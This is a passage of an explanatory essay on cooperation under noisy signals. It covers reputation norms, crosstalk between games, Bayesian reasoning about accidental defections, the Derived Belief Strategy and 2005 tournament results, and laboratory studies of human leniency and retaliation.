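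### Where tolerance helps and where it does not

Hilbe and colleagues then let each norm compete with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection in a population of 50, where players tended to copy those with higher payoffs. The benefit of help was five times its cost. The table lists six of the leading eight norms, where their verdicts differ, and the share of time each prevailed.

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | Share of time |
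|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% |
| Consistent Standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| Stern Judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0% |
| Staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50%, but with no cooperation |

Strictness does harm, but Simple Standing, the most lenient norm in the table, fails almost as badly as Stern Judging because under both norms a bad player who refuses another bad player becomes good (fourth column). Defectors can therefore regain a good reputation by refusing each other, and this gets easier as their number grows. In the fixed population of 90, Simple Standing players considered 31% of the defectors good.

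Defectors cannot take this route under any of the three norms that sustained cooperation. These norms also give some protection against honest disagreement. Under L1 and Staying, a good donor remains good after helping someone the observer considers bad, so Carl would still have considered Ben good. Under Consistent Standing, Carl would consider Ben bad, but bad players can recover by helping anyone, good or bad. Populations using this norm always recover from a single disagreement.

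But they do so slowly, and new errors accumulate in the meantime. Even when every interaction is observed, cooperation in a population that uses only Consistent Standing drops below 70% once the error rate passes 5%. When the norm has to compete, average cooperation rarely exceeds 65%. None of the eight norms therefore restores all the cooperation lost to private judgement, though tolerance in the right place restores part of it.

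Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, find one point in favour of strictness. Earlier models gave everyone the same error rate, but theirs lets some observers be more careless than others. Of the leading eight norms, Judging was the best protected against errors of assessment, because it heavily penalises careless people. Careless observers think worse of others than careful ones do under most of the other norms, but under Judging they think better of them, and so presumably give up more to help them. This might allow Judging to weed out carelessness over time, but it doesn't fix the norm's low cooperation. Le and Baek also describe how Judging splits a society into many hostile groups.

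A simpler approach is to ignore the recipient's reputation, as the norm called Image Score does. Under Image Score, helping is always good and refusing is always bad, so observers can't disagree about a donor merely because they disagree about the recipient. This stops a misreading from spreading in that way. But a donor who justly refuses a defector loses a good name, and theorists have long suspected that this makes the norm unstable. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* lists four norms as the most common in this research, and two of them, Image Score and Shunning, are not among the leading eight. Under Shunning, only helping a good recipient is good, so anyone who deals with a bad person becomes bad.

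Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) compared these norms in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another, and asked whether the first person was good or bad. They then simulated populations of 100 people who judged one another as the models had.

With public reputations, benefits five times the cost and a 1% error rate, cooperation reached about 96% for norms near Stern Judging, 75% near Simple Standing, 51% near Image Score and 24% near Shunning. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to Stern Judging, and its norm produced the most cooperation when reputations were public but almost none when each person judged privately. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm was close to Image Score and produced only moderate cooperation, but that level fell little when reputations became private.

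In most model families, larger and newer models had moved from Image Score towards Simple Standing. This shift improves cooperation if everyone shares one set of reputations, but may reduce it otherwise. When Pires and colleagues told models to judge in whatever way would maximise cooperation, every model they tested moved back towards Image Score.

### Ignorance, disagreement and gossip

Missing information does less harm than conflicting information. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) studies groups that share all reputations but fail to observe some actions. The missed observations did not change the conditions for stable cooperation. If the group observes only half of all actions, a donor's choice is half as likely to affect their reputation, but the resulting reputation lasts twice as long, so the two effects cancel.

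Cooperation becomes harder if a recipient's reputation is sometimes unknown. Suppose the group can identify it with probability q, and donors treat unknown recipients as having a good reputation. Having a good reputation then makes a difference only a fraction q of the time, so helping is worthwhile only if the benefit b exceeds the cost c divided by q. If reputations are known half the time, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. The group still agrees about reputations, unlike when members judge privately.

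Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out which norms are stable at any error rate when reputations are public. Some of these norms give every deviating player the same payoff, much as generous tit-for-tat, at its limit, does with Ann. They too assume that the whole group agrees on everyone's reputation.

People can often create this agreement by talking. Hilbe and colleagues cite experiments in which gossip changed people's beliefs and aligned their behaviour, even though they had all watched the same events. They suggest that norms which fail under private information may sustain full cooperation once people share and discuss what they saw. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a simulation in which self-interested language-model agents gossiped in plain language. The gossip could sustain cooperation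 when each agent read the others' messages before deciding what to do. The agents could already reason about social situations because they were trained models, so the result doesn't show that gossip would be enough for simpler players.

In the public models, everyone agrees on a verdict, but a false verdict spreads as easily as a true one. Cooperation survives because the person judged, like Ann with her referee, faces only one verdict and has one clear way to overturn it.

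### When one partner's behaviour affects another

Damage can also spread without any observers. Suppose Ben plays separate repeated games with Ann and Carl. Carl has just defected and Ann has just cooperated, but Ben defects against Ann because of what Carl did. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) calls this crosstalk. Ben may have confused his partners' past moves, or he may be deliberately passing on the treatment he received. The model treats both cases the same way. Before each move, there is a fixed probability, called the crosstalk rate, that the response a player planned for the previous partner replaces the one planned for the current partner.

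An ordinary execution error affects only the game in which it happens, but crosstalk carries defection from one game to another. A single unconditional defector can eventually turn a whole population of tit-for-tat players into defectors, no matter how low the crosstalk rate is or who plays whom. In the long run, each tit-for-tat player's cooperation rate is an average of the other players' rates. The defector's rate is always zero, which lowers the average, and nothing raises it again.

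Forgiveness does raise cooperation. Reiter and colleagues placed one defector in the middle of a five-by-five grid with 24 generous tit-for-tat players, who forgave a third of defections, and set the crosstalk rate at 50%. Only the defector's neighbours earned noticeably less, whereas tit-for-tat players in the same position stopped cooperating altogether. Crosstalk even helped generous populations recover faster from a single defection, because each player updated more often and every update tended towards cooperation.

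More crosstalk doesn't always call for more forgiveness, because players also respond to good treatment from one partner by helping another. Consider a group of 16 in which everyone plays with everyone else, help is worth three times what the helper gives up, and one member always defects. Without crosstalk, players who forgive a third of defections help the defector a third of the time. At a crosstalk rate of 50%, Reiter and colleagues' equations imply that they help the defector about 63% of the time, because they are often responding to help from the last player they met. The defector then earns more than they do.

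Players can therefore safely forgive less as crosstalk rises. In this group of 16, the limit falls from about 61% of defections without crosstalk to 33% at a crosstalk rate of 41%. The amount of forgiveness that gives cooperators the largest advantage over a defector is zero without crosstalk. As crosstalk increases, this amount rises at first because some forgiveness keeps defection from spreading, then falls when defection spreads anyway and it matters more to deny the defector any help.

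Forgiving players can also tolerate more crosstalk when each has fewer partners. When the 16 players stand in a circle and each plays with two neighbours, those who forgive a third of defections out-earn the defector up to a crosstalk rate of 85%, about double the 41% for the fully connected group. With two partners, the last person Ben met is often the person he is meeting now, and then crosstalk changes nothing. Other simulations let strategies evolve, with help worth ten times its cost and a crosstalk rate of 50%. Generous strategies established themselves on the circle and on a grid but not in the fully connected group.

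## Can a player tell an accident from a real defection?

The strategies described so far respond to an observed defection by a fixed rule. A player can also estimate how likely the defection is to be real. That probability depends on how often the signal is wrong and on how often partners actually defect, and the second factor is easy to forget.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose one act in a thousand is hostile, and Ben's signal is wrong 1% of the time for hostile and innocent acts alike. Out of 100,000 acts, 100 are hostile, and Ben gets a hostile signal for 99 of them. The other 99,900 are innocent, but he gets a hostile signal for 1% of those too, or 999. That makes 1,098 hostile signals, of which 99 are correct, so the chance that a hostile signal came from a hostile act is only about 9%.

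Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If h is the share of acts that are hostile, s the chance that a hostile act sets off an alarm, and f the chance that an innocent act does, then

P(hostile, given an alarm) = hs / [hs + (1 − h)f]

Odds are often easier to work with. Before the alarm, the odds of hostility are 1 to 999. An alarm is 99 times as likely after a hostile act as after an innocent one (0.99/0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 99. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by 99 again, to 9,801 to 999, or a probability of about 91%. An all-clear divides the odds by 99, so an alarm followed by an all-clear returns Ben's odds to 1 to 999.

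The chance of hostility with a 1% error rate is:

| Share of acts that are hostile | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

The same signal that is nearly conclusive among frequent defectors is almost worthless among people who hardly ever defect.

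This is an argument for leniency, but it assumes that both alarms are evidence about the same fact. If two witnesses report the same act, the calculation applies as it stands. Tit-for-two-tats instead waits for a second defection in the next round. That helps only if hostility lasts, meaning that Ann either has turned against Ben and will keep defecting or has not turned at all. Each new move is then further evidence of whether she has turned. If she defects on purpose only once, her next move gives Ben no evidence about the last one, which is why a partner who defects every other round can exploit tit-for-two-tats.

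### When a second alarm adds little

Two readings are independent if, given what Ann really did, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Repeated readings by the same detector are often not independent. A filter that mistakes a joke for a threat will probably make the same mistake when it reads the joke again.

Suppose the second reading simply repeats the first with probability r and is otherwise independent. With one hostile act in a thousand, two alarms then give these chances of hostility:

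| Chance that the second reading repeats the first | Chance of hostility after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

Even a little correlation removes much of the second alarm's value, and more readings may not restore it. If one innocent act in a thousand has some feature that the detector always misreads, such acts are as common as hostile ones, so no number of alarms from that detector can raise the chance of hostility above about 50%. Ben would learn more by checking once with a different method, such as asking someone else who was there.

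### When punishing beats waiting

Knowing the chance of hostility does not yet tell Ben what to do, because his two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let p be the chance that Ann is hostile, and let waiting mean that Ben cooperates for one more round and then decides again. If she is hostile, waiting costs him L points. If she is innocent, punishing her costs him W points. Punishing is better when pL > (1 − p)W, which means

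p > W / (W + L)

If Ann is hostile and will defect in every round from now on, Ben loses 1 point by waiting a round before he punishes her, since he gets 0 from cooperating and would get 1 from defecting. If she is innocent, his loss from punishing her depends on how she responds. If she retaliates once and Ben accepts it, he loses 1 point, the same as a contrite player loses after a slip. If they fall into alternating punishments, he loses half a point a round. If she plays grim trigger with 100 rounds left, he gets 5 points once and 1 point in each of the other 99 rounds, a total of 104 instead of 300.

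| Result of a wrong punishment | Cost, W | Punish if the chance of hostility is above | Alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retaliation, which Ben accepts | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| Alternating punishments for 50 rounds | 25 | 96% | 3 |
| No more cooperation for 100 rounds | 196 | 99.5% | 3 |

The last column assumes independent alarms and one hostile act in a thousand. The harm from a wrong punishment rises almost two-hundredfold down the table, but the number of alarms Ben needs rises only from two to three because each alarm is strong evidence. With noisier signals, he would have to wait longer.

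Tit-for-tat punishes after a single alarm. If one act in a thousand is hostile, this is justified only if waiting after a hostile act does about ten times as much harm as punishing an innocent one. That could be true if a second hostile act would do damage the player cannot undo. If the two mistakes do equal harm, punishing after a single alarm is justified when at least one act in a hundred is hostile.

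This reasoning assumes that the rate of hostility is fixed, but a partner who knows that Ben ignores first alarms may start to defect more often. Deterring such a partner requires harsher punishment when signals are poor, as in Kayaba and colleagues' game, even though each alarm is then weaker evidence of hostility. If signals are only 60% accurate, an alarm multiplies the odds of hostility by just 1.5. Waiting for better evidence makes most sense when partners don't adjust their conduct to what Ben will tolerate. If they do, he may have to punish some acts that he thinks were probably innocent.

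### Learning what is normal for this partner

Ben will rarely know how often partners turn hostile, but he can learn how Ann usually behaves and look for departures from it. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, the computer scientists Au and Nau (2006) call their version of this idea symbolic noise detection.

Au and Nau take an example from a British officer's story about the First World War. His men and the Germans were standing on their parapets when a salvo landed but did no damage. Both sides took cover and the British began swearing, until a German climbed back up and shouted an apology, blaming the "damned Prussian artillery". Au and Nau argue that the apology was convincing because it fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour, which had already given the British good reason to think these men wanted peace.

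Au and Nau's program, the Derived Belief Strategy or DBS, has no apologies to go on, only moves. It works like this:

1. It keeps a model of the partner with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each rule gives the probability that the partner will cooperate next. At the start the model is simply tit-for-tat.
2. When the partner has made the same move several times running in one of these situations, DBS treats that response as a fixed rule. Where it has found no pattern, it uses an average of past moves that gives recent ones more weight.
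3. If the partner breaks a fixed rule, DBS marks the departure as a suspected accident and starts counting. Meanwhile it plays as though the rule still held.
4. If the partner follows the rule the next time the same situation arises, DBS resets the count to zero. If the violations pass a set limit first, it accepts that the partner has changed and begins learning new fixed rules. It keeps the old ones as a stopgap until the partner's moves contradict them.

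For example, DBS may have learned that Ann cooperates whenever both players have just cooperated. If she defects after a round of mutual cooperation, DBS still cooperates. If she cooperates after the next such round, DBS treats the earlier defection as an accident.

To choose each move, DBS looks 60 rounds ahead and picks the option with the highest expected total payoff, assuming that the partner will keep behaving as the model predicts. That assumption is false, since DBS's own moves may change the partner's behaviour, but Au and Nau found that it led to fairly good choices. Against a partner modelled as tit-for-tat, the calculation always selects cooperation, even straight after a defection.

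Au and Nau think a running average of Ann's behaviour would not do as well, because errors sometimes come close together and distort the average. If 10% of moves go wrong, a 200-round match has an 84% chance of containing two errors in a row, a 16% chance of three and a 1.8% chance of four. A related program of theirs, which relied on such averages and had no noise detection, finished far behind DBS in the tournament described below, at around 30th in three runs and around 70th in the other two. The comparison is only suggestive, because that program also had its own rule for when to forgive.

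The most successful version of DBS set the limit at four violations, so it revised its assessment of the other player only after a fifth. That limit is reasonable by Bayes' rule. With a 10% error rate, each observed defection multiplies the odds that the other player is hostile by only 9. If the probability of hostility starts at one in a thousand, three defections in a row raise it to 42%, and five raise it to 98%. But DBS only counts violations and doesn't calculate these probabilities. Au and Nau say that a proper statistical test would probably be better.

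### The 2005 tournament

Au and Nau entered DBS in the noisy section of a 2005 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. The 165 programs played matches of 200 rounds, and every move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite. The switched move counted for the score, but the program that had made it was not told, which ruled out contrition.

The best version of DBS came third, with an average of 408.0 points a match. All nine versions finished in the top 25, seven of them in the top ten, so the result does not seem to depend on one lucky choice of settings. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th with 388.4 points and tit-for-tat 33rd with 388.2.

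The two programs that scored above DBS, BWIN with 433.8 points and IMM01 with 414.1, were helped by other programs from the same participant. The rules let each participant submit up to 20 programs, and three participants entered teams of one leader and 19 helpers. Perukrishnen Vytelingum, who entered BWIN, co-wrote *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), which describes how members of such a team can recognise one another by a prearranged sequence of opening moves. After that, the leader defected and the helper cooperated. The helpers defected against all other programs to keep rival scores down.

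This greatly reduced cooperation. Both players cooperated in 31% of rounds among the 105 programs outside the teams, but in 13% across the whole tournament. The teams also scored poorly as groups. BWIN and its helpers averaged 379.9 points, and IMM01 and its helpers averaged 351.7.

*An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) recalculated the scores without matches with some of the helpers. DBS overtook IMM01 once three helpers were removed from each team, and BWIN once nine were removed. *Synthesis of Strategies for Non-Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Au, 2008) reports that DBS would have averaged about 487 points with no helpers.

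Au had also submitted 20 programs, and the versions of DBS cooperated unusually well with one another, which could have inflated their scores. But when Au left out 18 of the 20, most programs' scores fell, including those of other entrants, so Au's programs had been raising other entrants' scores too. DBS also lost less than several of its closest rivals.

Au and Nau report how often each outcome occurred in matches against the 105 programs outside the teams, which helps explain how DBS beat the simpler strategies. The points in the last column are calculated from those shares.

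| | Both cooperate | Exploited by partner | Exploits partner | Both defect | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
| DBS | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |

DBS maintained mutual cooperation as often as tit-for-two-tats did but was exploited less. Tit-for-two-tats applies the same fixed tolerance to reliable partners and cheats, whereas DBS stops tolerating a partner's defections once they form a pattern.

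A later, larger test supports the result. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues ran 50,000 repetitions of a tournament between 176 strategies, with 5% noise and no colluding teams. DBS had the highest average, 2.573 points a round, and won at least three-quarters of the repetitions. A small neural network that Harper and colleagues had trained in noisy matches came second, with 2.534 points.

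DBS did less well when errors were rarer. With its default settings, it did not win at 1% noise, and it came twelfth with no noise. This is probably because its tolerance was set for a noisier game. If only one move in a hundred goes wrong, two or three violations are strong evidence of a real defection, and waiting for more lets a defector go unpunished for longer. Au's dissertation recommends switching the tolerance off when there is no noise, but a player would first have to estimate the noise level.

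### Disguised defections and unpredictable partners

DBS separates accidents from changes of behaviour by whether they persist, so it cannot tell occasional deliberate defections from accidents. Au and Nau acknowledge this limitation and call a partner who defects this way a hypocrite.

Some hypocrites could be detected over a long match. With 10% errors, a partner who always means to cooperate defects by accident about 20 times in 200 rounds, give or take about four. One who also plans to defect in a tenth of the rounds will defect about 36 times in total. DBS would still miss this, because it resets its count whenever the partner goes back to the rule, but a player who kept a running total would notice. A hypocrite who plans a defection only once in 50 rounds will defect about 23 times, and no test could reliably tell that from bad luck within a single match. The harm is limited, though,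 because planned defections have to be rare to go undetected.

The method also needs a partner with a stable pattern. Many strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma have one, which fits Axelrod's view that it pays to be clear. Even generous tit-for-tat is predictable after its partner cooperates. A partner who plays at random, however, follows no rule that a defection could break. The best reply to such a partner is to defect every time, but DBS does this only after dropping its initial assumption that the partner plays tit-for-tat. Grim trigger, which stops cooperating much sooner, scored slightly better than DBS against the random program in 2005.

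DBS can also defect by mistake, and the outcome then depends on how its partner responds. If the partner retaliates once, DBS treats the retaliation as another accident and mutual cooperation resumes. If the partner never forgives, as with grim trigger, DBS cannot restore cooperation, however accurate its inferences are.

Players who can talk could report their accidents, as the German soldier did. Au and Nau doubt that any such system could be foolproof between players who do not fully trust each other, because a player who defected on purpose could also claim it was an accident.

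## How do people respond when signals are noisy?

The Derived Belief Strategy ignores a defection that breaks a partner's usual pattern unless more follow. Many people do something similar when they know that moves can go wrong. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested this in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012) by having 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another on computers at a Harvard laboratory.

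After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted about eight rounds on average, and then everyone got a new partner. In the main treatments the computer switched one intended move in eight to its opposite. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had switched their own move, but not when it had switched their partner's.

A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. Always defecting is the only equilibrium when the benefit is 3 points, but the larger benefits also allow cooperative equilibria. In the last four games of each session, players chose to cooperate in 32% of rounds when the benefit was 3 points and in 49% to 61% of rounds when it was larger.

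### The first defection

Fudenberg and colleagues measured how often players cooperated just after a partner's first defection. In the noisy games with cooperative equilibria, players cooperated 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in games without errors. Part of that gap comes from comparing different experiments, because the error-free figures include two earlier studies with other payoffs. But a gap remains when the payoffs are the same. With the largest benefit, players cooperated after 42% of first defections in games without errors, 77% when one move in 16 went wrong, and 66% when one in eight did.

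Many players said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to error. But noise alone did not make players lenient, since they let fewer than a third of first defections pass when the benefit of cooperation was smallest.

How often players were right to blame a defection on error depends on when it came. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that, with the largest benefit, about 23% of players always meant to defect. If all the others meant to cooperate until someone defected, Bayes' rule implies that a defection in round 1 came from a constant defector about 68% of the time. The chance was only 23% if the partner had cooperated in round 1 and defected in round 2, and 4% if the defection followed two cooperative rounds. Leniency is therefore well justified if the partner cooperated at the start, but poorly justified if the partner defected in round 1.

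Players were slower to cooperate again once they had started to punish. In the games with cooperative equilibria, at an error rate of one in eight, they resumed cooperating in the next round 18% to 33% of the time. These figures overstate forgiveness in the strict sense because they include players who waited for their partner to cooperate first.

### Which strategies earned most

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how many players used each of 20 strategies, then simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix of players. The table gives average points per game at an error rate of one in eight. "Patient grim trigger" stops cooperating for good only after three consecutive rounds in which either player defected.

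| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Patient grim trigger | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |
| Always-cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |

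When the benefit from cooperation was smallest, always-defect earned the most. At each larger benefit, the most successful strategy that people used was a lenient one, and about 60% of players used lenient strategies. Only 6% to 9% used tit-for-tat, and there was no sign of anyone using win-stay, lose-shift.

However, the lenient strategies' lead over tit-for-tat was only 4% at most. A retaliation cycle has little time to do damage in eight rounds. Giving up on a partner after one defection reduced earnings much more. With the largest benefit, ordinary grim trigger earned 18% less than the patient version, although neither resumes cooperating after giving up.

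Even so, 14% to 23% of players in these three treatments always defected. In the treatment with the largest benefit from cooperation, they could have earned about 40% more by playing strategies like tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players, some of whom hardly ever tried cooperating, had too little experience of cooperation to learn what it would bring.

Players could also have exploited others' leniency, but none did. A player who defected in the first round and then switched to a lenient strategy could have earned slightly more than any strategy in use. The best strategy in use earned 5.3% less than the best of these exploitative strategies when the benefit was twice the cost, and 0.2% less when the benefit was largest.

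Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that players were lenient mainly for strategic reasons rather than out of kindness. At the end of each session, players decided how much money to give to a stranger, and the more generous givers were no more likely than others to let a first defection pass.

### When people see only a signal

The Harvard players saw every move as it was actually made. Kayaba and colleagues gave each player only a private signal of the other's move. Their 108 University of Tokyo students played three repeated games with signals that were 90% accurate and three with signals that were 60% accurate. About half began with the more accurate signals. Each game had an expected length of 30 rounds.

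In equilibrium, players retaliate less when signals are more accurate. The students did the reverse.

| | 90% accurate | 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 67% | 36% |
| Cooperation in the first round | 78% | 44% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 85% | 44% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 34% | 27% |
| Retaliation intensity, observed | 0.508 | 0.165 |
| Retaliation intensity, predicted | 0.235 | 0.94 |

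Retaliation intensity is the gap between how often people cooperate after a good signal and after a bad one, so it can be low even when people defect often. The students defected more when signals were less accurate, but almost regardless of which signal they saw.

This gave their partners the wrong incentives. A player who cooperated gave up 10 points. With the accurate signals, cooperating made the other player more likely to cooperate next time, which brought back about 22 points on average, more than twice what deterrence required. With the poor signals it brought back less than 2 points, so a self-interested partner would have done better to defect all the time.

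The students' behaviour makes more sense as a response to evidence. People who punish when they feel sure of an offence will react more strongly to a bad signal if signals are usually right. Kayaba and colleagues propose a model in which players value reciprocity for its own sake and sometimes choose at random, with both tendencies varying with the accuracy of the signals. They developed the model to explain these results, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

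The Tokyo and Harvard studies also reached different conclusions about how people hold back from retaliating. Kayaba and colleagues estimate that about 70% of their subjects used some version of generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random. Fudenberg and colleagues found that their players were lenient mostly by waiting for further defections. The difference in what players could see may explain this, since defections are easier to count than unreliable signals.

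Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that players were much less patient when they had to infer their partners' moves from their own earnings. The computer randomly raised or lowered each payoff. In the paper's worked example, a cooperating player earns 48 points if the partner cooperates and 13 if the partner defects, plus or minus up to 24. If the player earns 50, the partner must have cooperated, and if the player earns 10, the partner must have defected. But about 27% of payoffs fall between 24 and 37, where either move is possible. Players also got a rough indication of whether the partner's payoff was high or low.

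Players cooperated less with random payments than in the same game without them, where most players used tit-for-tat. More players always defected when the game included random payments, and those who still responded to their partner's conduct mostly used grim trigger.

The Harvard players may have been so much more forgiving because they could at least be sure that both sides had seen a defection. Evans and Sesmero's players could hope that their own defections would go unnoticed and fear that they were missing their partner's. Evans and Sesmero argue that both thoughts encourage people to defect, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains uncertain.

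### How strict reciprocity looks to the other side

An error can also change what people think of each other. Van Lange and colleagues studied this using a game where a participant and a partner each gave the other between 0 and 10 coins a round. A coin was worth twice as much to the person who received it. The partner was really a computer program that returned either exactly what the participant had given in the previous round or one coin more.

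The game lasted 53 rounds. For some participants, the computer removed two coins from an intended gift in eight of those rounds, affecting the participant's gifts, the partner's, or each in turn. Van Lange and colleagues analyzed data from 184 people after excluding 21 others, most of whom had misunderstood the game or the errors.

| Partner's rule | Coins participants gave, no errors | Coins participants gave, with errors |
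|---|---|---|
| Return the same number | 7.6 | 4.6 to 5.5 |
| Return one more | 6.8 | 6.3 to 6.8 |

Without errors, the two rules did about equally well, and the difference in the first column is not statistically significant. Errors greatly reduced giving to the strict partner but had no clear effect on giving to the generous one. If two players only match each other, they don't recover the coins lost to an error, but a partner who adds one coin to each reply can make up a two-coin loss in two replies.

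Generosity did not lower the partner's own earnings. Averaged over all conditions, the generous partner earned 7.97 a round and the strict partner earned 7.86. Participants gave enough in return to make up for the extra coins, and they kept the rest of the gain.

Participants also thought less of the strict partner when there were errors, but their opinion of the generous partner hardly changed. Van Lange and colleagues suggest that good impressions protect cooperation, but they measured impressions only after the game, so participants may instead have thought well of a partner because the game had gone well.

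In *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations* (2009), Klapwijk and Van Lange looked more closely at those impressions. Participants and a programmed partner took turns delivering parcels for each other through a virtual city. The person delivering earned more by taking longer, but the other person lost more than twice that amount. In some rounds, roadblocks held the partner up for seven seconds. Participants knew that this could happen but not when it had.

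Klapwijk and Van Lange's first study, with 204 people, compared a tit-for-tat partner with partners who were always fast or always slow. Roadblocks reduced cooperation with the tit-for-tat partner but had no significant effect on cooperation with the other two. People did not take advantage of the partner who was always fast, at least over the eight rounds. The researchers suggest that effort may impress people more than a gift of coins.

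The second study, with 122 people, compared a tit-for-tat partner with one who delivered four seconds faster than the participant had and one four seconds slower. Three of the nine rounds had harmful roadblocks. The table shows how much participants trusted each partner and how strongly they thought the partner wanted to do better than them.

| Partner | Trust, no roadblocks | Trust, roadblocks | Seen as competitive, no roadblocks | Seen as competitive, roadblocks |
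|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 4.30 | 4.22 | 2.65 | 3.05 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4.17 | 3.18 | 2.84 | 5.23 |
| Stingy | 2.83 | 2.47 | 5.50 | 5.65 |

Without roadblocks, participants judged tit-for-tat about as trustworthy and uncompetitive as the generous partner. With roadblocks, they judged it almost as competitive as the stingy partner, although it was following the same rule. Ben's mistaken belief that Ann started the trouble can therefore lead him to misjudge her character too.

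The effect on cooperation was weaker in this study. Roadblocks reduced average cooperation with the generous and tit-for-tat partners by similar amounts, but when there were roadblocks, participants gradually delivered faster for the generous partner and not for the tit-for-tat one. Generosity also made a partner seem weaker.

### Seeing what a partner meant

If people are lenient because they cannot tell accidents from attacks, showing them a partner's intentions should help. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested this with the Harvard game. The computer still carried out the wrong move one time in eight, but some players saw both the move their partner had chosen and the move the computer had carried out. The comparison involved 338 people, 128 of them new and the rest from the earlier experiment.

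Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors. It did so even when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, where cooperation is an equilibrium if players can see intentions but not if they see only moves. More than two-thirds of players ignored the outcome and responded only to the intention. Some of the others took account of both, in one of two ways:

| Partner meant to | Computer carried out | Response to intention alone | Punitive response | Tolerant response |
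|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | Defection | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Defect | Cooperation | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Defect | Defection | Defect | Defect | Defect |

When there was little to gain from cooperation (a benefit 1.5 times the cost), about 15% of players were punitive and held accidents against their partners. When there was a lot to gain (a benefit four times the cost), about 19% were tolerant and could let a failed attack go unpunished.

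Players who could see intentions also used simpler strategies, which depended on nothing earlier than the last round. Rand and colleagues infer that many players in the earlier experiment had looked back over more rounds to work out what their partners meant to do. This supports the view that players are lenient partly to gather evidence.

### Saying what you meant

Outside a laboratory, people usually have to take someone's word that a harmful act was an accident. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested whether an unverified claim could have the same effect. Their 312 participants, at the University of Nottingham, played a similar game with the same error rate. Some had to send a message with every move, stating which move they had chosen. The message always arrived correctly, but it could be false.

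Messages raised cooperation in the first round from 47% to 60% when the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, but lowered it from 39% to 28% when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least once, and lies were more common when the benefit was smaller. People became more willing to admit to a deliberate defection as a game went on, perhaps because they disliked lying or wanted their partner to know that the defection was a punishment.

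Arechar and colleagues tentatively suggest that people believe "I meant to cooperate" only if the speaker has something to gain from cooperating. Otherwise, the message may make them suspicious. When the benefit of cooperating was 1.5 times the cost, seeing a partner's real intention increased cooperation at Harvard, while hearing about it reduced cooperation at Nottingham. Au and Nau's doubts about letting players report their own accidents therefore seem justified when the benefit of cooperating is low, but too pessimistic when it is high.

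### When people misjudge the size of a blow

In all these games the errors came from outside, through a switched move, a missing coin or a roadblock. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill et al., 2003) showed that people can escalate a conflict without such an error. Two people took turns pressing on each other's finger through a device that measured the force. The experimenters told each of them to press back exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, but the force rose by about 40% at each turn.

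This appears to happen because people feel a force less strongly when they produce it themselves. In a second test, people tried to reproduce a force that a machine had applied to one of their fingers. They pressed too hard when they used their other hand to press on the finger, but were much more accurate when they controlled the machine with a joystick. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the effects of its own movements and reduces the sensation.

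Force would rise by 40% a turn if people felt their own push at about 71% of its real strength. At that rate, it would nearly double every two turns. Both people could honestly say that they had only returned the force they received, though each had pushed harder than that.

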